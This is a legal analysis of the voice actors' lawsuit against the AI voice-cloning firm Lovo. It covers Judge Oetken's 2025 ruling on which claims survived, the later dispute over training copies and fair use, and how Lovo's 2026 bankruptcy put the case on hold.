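A defendant who files a motion to dismiss argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge hears no witnesses and assumes the alleged facts are true. He draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor and decides whether the facts support a plausible legal claim. He does not have to accept a bare conclusion, such as "Lovo infringed our copyrights", without facts to support it. Claims that survive the motion can go to trial, where the plaintiff has to prove them.

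For this reason, some of Oetken's sentences are easy to mistake for findings. For example, when he wrote that Lovo "resold Plaintiffs' voices", he was restating what the actors allege.

| Claim | Result | Whose claim |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Both actors |
| Sections 50 and 51 | Survived | Both actors |
| State consumer law | Survived | Both actors |
| Copyright: direct reuse of a recording | Survived | Sage only |
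| Copyright: training | Dismissed, with permission to amend | Both actors |
| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed | Both actors |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | Both actors |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | Both actors |

Pollock Cohen (2025) announced that it had won "a series of key rulings", while Lovo's lawyers later stressed that the judge had dismissed most of the claims. Both descriptions are fair. The claims that survived were the ones closest to the actors' grievance, which is that Lovo broke a promise and sold their voices without consent.

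### Contract

Lovo argued that it had no enforceable contract with either actor under New York's Statute of Frauds, which requires a signed writing for an agreement that the parties cannot complete within a year. It said the Fiverr messages left out important terms and did not identify everyone involved. The actors replied that the statute did not apply because the deals were for recordings that took only days to deliver. Oetken disagreed because the promise the actors accuse Lovo of breaking was a limit on use with no end date.

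Oetken let the claim proceed anyway, because the messages could plausibly serve as the signed writing. They described the recordings, the price and the limits on use. The statute accepts "any symbol" as a signature if the sender means to be bound by it, so a username was enough, and Lovo could not defeat the claim on the ground that its agents had hidden their names. Oetken added that the same statute requires real names for auction sales, which suggests that legislators did not require them for other contracts.

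One step in this reasoning is less secure because Oetken took it from a New York appeals court decision about settlements by email. He acknowledged that no appeals court in the state appeared to have extended that decision to the Statute of Frauds.

Lovo also argued that Fiverr's terms of service had given it the rights it needed. Oetken thought the terms could plausibly mean that a voice-over client gets only a limited license, and that the messages had narrowed it further. The answer may depend on whether the parties accepted Fiverr's terms before or after they exchanged the messages, which the complaint does not specify. Lovo could not easily reject both the terms and the messages, because without them, Oetken wrote, it "would essentially have stolen Plaintiffs' recordings outright." In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, Tushnet (2025) draws a practical lesson about the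 hazards of "not contracting properly with people you don't employ."

### Sections 50 and 51

These sections of New York's Civil Rights Law gave Lehrman his most direct claim. A plaintiff must show that the defendant used his name, picture or voice in New York for advertising or trade without his written consent.

Lovo mainly argued that the law does not cover voice clones of living people. In 2021 the legislature added a section on the "digital replica" of a dead person, and Lovo reasoned that by mentioning only the dead, it had left out the living. Oetken concluded instead that the legislature had no need to add living people, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in a case against the video game company Take-Two, that a computer-generated image of a living person could count as a "portrait". He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", and thought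 "voice" was probably the broader word because it does not refer to any particular medium.

Lovo also pointed out that it had sold the voices under invented names. New York courts have often dismissed claims about fictional characters who share some traits with a real person, but Oetken wrote that copying a whole voice was different from borrowing a few traits. If a new name were enough to avoid liability, he wrote, the law would have a "massive, judicially created loophole".

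The judge readily found the other requirements met. Lovo advertised online across the country and allegedly had many customers in New York, and it used Kyle Snow in tutorials and promotional articles. As evidence that Kyle Snow resembled Lehrman's voice, the judge accepted declarations from industry professionals and Lovo's claim that its copies were "practically indistinguishable" from real voices. Lovo later argued that a court cannot consider unsworn declarations at this stage. Even if that is right, the court could still consider Lovo's claim, although it described the company's technology in general rather than Kyle Snow.

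### The one-year time limit

A plaintiff must sue under Section 51 within one year, normally counted from when the defendant first publishes the offending material, even if the plaintiff discovers it later. Kyle Snow was allegedly Genny's default voice from 2021, so under that rule Lehrman's year would have run out in 2022, before he had traced the voice to Lovo.

Republication starts a new one-year limitations period. A second edition of a book would count as republication, but a late sale of a first-edition copy would not. Lovo's product, Genny, is more like a new edition because it generates a new recording whenever a subscriber enters a script. "If the republication exception is applicable anywhere, it is here," Oetken wrote.

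Lehrman and Sage sued on May 16, 2024, so the time limit allows claims over events since May 16, 2023. They allege that new customers could generate speech in both voices until the end of September 2023, which would put about four and a half months of new clips within the limit. The *Deadline Strike Talk* episode of June 20 falls within that period, as does Lovo's article on the best male voices, published the next day. The YouTube videos about Russian military equipment date from 2022 or earlier, so they fall outside it.

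Oetken decided only that the actors might plausibly prove that every clip counts as republication, and that Lovo has the burden of showing that they sued too late. Lovo could still argue that its customers published most of the clips. Even if the actors won on this point, the exception might not revive claims over clips from 2021 and 2022, so Lehrman might recover for only a small part of the time that Lovo sold his alleged clone.

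### Consumer law

New York's General Business Law prohibits deceptive business practices and false advertising. Lovo objected that the actors were not its customers and that its advertising had not misled them. Oetken answered that a business can sue a competitor that takes its sales by deceiving customers.

The deception at issue was Lovo's promise that subscribers got full commercial rights. If the actors are right about Sections 50 and 51, a subscriber who used Kyle Snow in an advertisement could also be liable to Lehrman, and would therefore have paid for a product worth less than Lovo promised. This claim therefore depends heavily on the Civil Rights Law claim. Oetken thought Lovo's promise was correct under federal trademark and copyright law.

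The assurances to Lehrman on Fiverr do not count here, because they were part of a private deal and not aimed at consumers. The actors also gave up the three claims they had brought on behalf of Lovo's customers and conceded that "John Doe", the anonymous customer in the amended complaint, "does not exist".

### Trademark

Lovo argued that trademark law cannot protect a voice and that the actors were not celebrities. Oetken disagreed on both points. Other courts have protected voices, and the test is whether consumers are likely to be confused, not whether the plaintiff is famous.

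Oetken dismissed the claim for a reason Lovo had barely developed. A trademark identifies where a product comes from, but a client who hires Lehrman is buying the voice itself. Oetken compared this with a 1990 case in which the daughters of the baseball player Babe Ruth sued over photographs of him in a calendar. They lost, despite his fame, because the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it.

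Oetken also tested the actors' theory with a hypothetical newcomer to the industry whose natural voice sounds very similar to Lehrman's. Because trademark law does not require intent or an exact match, the actors' theory would seem to let Lehrman sue the newcomer simply for working.

Lovo allegedly built the voice from Lehrman's recordings, but the trademark theory had no clear way to distinguish this from a newcomer happening to sound like him. Sections 50 and 51 handle the two cases better, because the newcomer would be using his own voice.

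Oetken also worried that people can sell trademark rights. He cited the case of the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, who assigned his rights to the Cousteau Society before he died. The society successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business.

The actors' federal false advertising claim failed partly because the statute covers only false statements about a product's nature, qualities or geographic origin. Following earlier cases, Oetken held that a false claim to have a license is not such a statement. New York's consumer law does not have this limit, so the promise of commercial rights could support a claim under state law.

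### Copyright and fraud

Federal copyright law lets the owner of a recording stop others from copying its actual sounds. It expressly allows new recordings that imitate those sounds, so a skilled impressionist does not infringe. The Kyle Snow clone generates speech from scripts that Lehrman never recorded, so Oetken treated that speech as imitation. He left open whether a clone would infringe if it reproduced an existing recording perfectly, word for word, because the actors had not alleged that.

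Sage's claim over direct reuse was much simpler, since Lovo had allegedly played part of her original recording to investors and in online videos. The investor presentation dated from 2020, but the three-year limit for copyright claims starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it. Lehrman has no equivalent claim because he does not allege that Lovo played his original recordings in public.

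Oetken dismissed Lehrman's claim that Lovo had defrauded him by lying, for two reasons. New York limits fraud damages to what the victim actually lost, not what he might have earned, and Lovo had paid Lehrman the agreed $1,200. Contract law also normally governs a promise that the other side never meant to keep, and it already covered this one. Oetken held that the Civil Rights Law displaces claims of unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition when they concern the use of someone's identity.

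### The fight over training

Oetken dismissed the training claim because the actors repeatedly said that Lovo had used their recordings to train Genny but did not explain what training was. He therefore could not tell which of their rights Lovo had allegedly infringed. He thought they could fix this by using public information about how such models work, even without access to Lovo's software. He did not allow them to rewrite any other claim, because most of the other problems were legal rather than factual.

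They filed a second amended complaint on July 31, 2025. MLex's *Lovo faces amended US claims over AI-powered voice 'clones'* (2025) quotes their accusation that Lovo marketed stolen voices "under false pretenses". The new complaint described the two possible training methods and the conversion of the recordings into spectrograms, or charts of sound. It also alleged that Lovo reprocessed the original recordings whenever it updated Genny or the two voices.

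Lovo moved to dismiss the claim on September 15, calling it guesswork. It also argued that a spectrogram is a chart and contains no sound, so converting a recording into one does not copy "actual sounds" as the law requires. The actors replied in Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025) that the conversion is more like turning a CD into an MP3 file. If Lovo converted the spectrograms back into audio, they said, a listener would hear no difference.

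That probably overstates it, because the mel-spectrograms the actors mention usually leave out some information about the sound wave, which software has to estimate when turning the chart back into audio. But the result can be very close to the original, and an MP3 also discards information. Another possible answer for the actors was that Lovo used more than charts if it used a generative adversarial network and compared the clones with the real recordings themselves, though they did not know whether it had used this method.

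Lovo also challenged the allegation that it had copied the recordings "hundreds of thousands of times". Its lawyers pointed out that the complaint used such numbers to describe training methods in general, not anything Lovo was known to have done. A model may well process the same recording many times, but each pass does not necessarily create a new copy in the legal sense. The actors did not need to prove that many copies, because one unauthorized copy can infringe.

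Two of Lovo's other arguments relied on the July ruling. Lovo called the training claim a disguised version of the claim over the clones' speech, which Oetken had already dismissed. It also argued that anything it took was either an unprotected quality, such as pitch, or a unit of sound too small to matter. The actors answered that the ruling covered only the finished clones, while the training claim was about Lovo's use of complete recordings to make them.

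Lovo's last defense was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors:

| Factor | Lovo | The actors |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Training AI is very different from the research and test scripts for which the actors recorded | Both sides wanted to make money from professional voice recordings |
| Nature of the work | The recordings have little creative content, and Lovo wrote the scripts | The recordings and the copies served the same purpose |
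| Amount used | The public never received the copies | Lovo copied every recording in full |
| Effect on the market | Nobody else was going to buy these recordings | Cheap clones reduce demand for the actors' own voices |

Lovo's first argument relied on the same assurances that the actors say Lovo broke. The actors called this "absurd" and said Lovo could not benefit from "its own lies".

Lovo had better support in two California rulings from June 2025, in which judges found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books to train language models. The actors tried to distinguish only the Anthropic ruling, arguing that Lovo had trained its model to replicate particular people's voices and so hurt the market for those voices. This difference is real, and it makes their account of the economic harm convincing. They cited the Meta ruling in their favor because the judge had written that copyright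 owners will often win if they can show market harm. Lovo answered that the same judge had found for Meta on that issue. But the fourth fair-use factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, which here means Lehrman's 104 recordings. The harm to his career comes from a voice that sounds like him, and Oetken had already held that copyright does not protect a voice.

The actors' best short-term argument was that the judge should wait, because fair use usually depends on facts and only Lovo knew how it had trained its software. The parties were still gathering evidence, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *lerhman v lovo* records that Oetken extended the evidence deadline to January 20 and then to May 5, 2026. He had scheduled a hearing on the motion for June 16.

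### The bankruptcy

On May 27, 2026, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in New York, in which a trustee gathers and sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo told Oetken in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that the filing had triggered an automatic stay, which stops creditors from pursuing lawsuits against the company, collecting on earlier judgments or seizing its property. Oetken put the case on hold and canceled every conference and deadline "pending further order", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy*. That included the June 16 hearing, so he did not rule on the new training claim. Lovo had not yet had to admit or deny the surviving allegations, because its answer was due only after that ruling.

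Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) dates Oetken's order to Thursday, May 28. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* gives June 11, which cannot be right because Bloomberg Law reported the order on May 29.

Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. A company with assets almost 14 times its liabilities would not normally need to go bankrupt. The most likely explanation is that Lovo left the actors' lawsuit out of its liabilities or gave it no value, as a company may do when it disputes a claim and no court has set an amount. The $5 million mentioned in the complaint is about 20 times Lovo's stated assets. The Miami Herald wrote that the lawsuit forced Lovo into bankruptcy, which is plausible, but it quoted nobody from the company and cited no document that gave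 a reason.

The stay pauses Lehrman's contract, Civil Rights Law and consumer claims against Lovo without deciding them. He cannot pursue them in Oetken's court unless the bankruptcy judge, Lisa Beckerman, lifts the stay or it ends. He can instead seek a share of whatever the trustee, Alan Nisselson, collects.

That share may be nothing. The Miami Herald reported that the court had listed the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, meaning creditors should not expect payment. The label is provisional, and creditors usually get a chance to file claims if the trustee later finds money. The label is hard to reconcile with $245,224 in assets, unless lenders have first claim to them or they are hard to sell, as software can be. Even if the whole sum went to a class of 500 actors, each would get about $490, before subtracting the trustee's costs and any debts with priority.

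Chapter 7 does not cancel a company's debts as it often does a person's, so Lehrman could in principle resume the suit after the bankruptcy ends, but Lovo would probably have nothing left to pay him with. The stay ordinarily protects only the bankrupt company, so it would not by itself prevent a suit against Lovo's founders or customers. But the one-year limit could bar a new Section 51 claim over clips from 2023.

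The trustee's sales may also matter to Lehrman because Lovo's property could include his recordings or the software behind Kyle Snow, although the published total does not list individual items. If a buyer put the voice back on sale, that would be a new commercial use, and Lehrman could argue that it gave him a new claim and another year to bring it. As of June 2026, his case against Lovo was still on hold.
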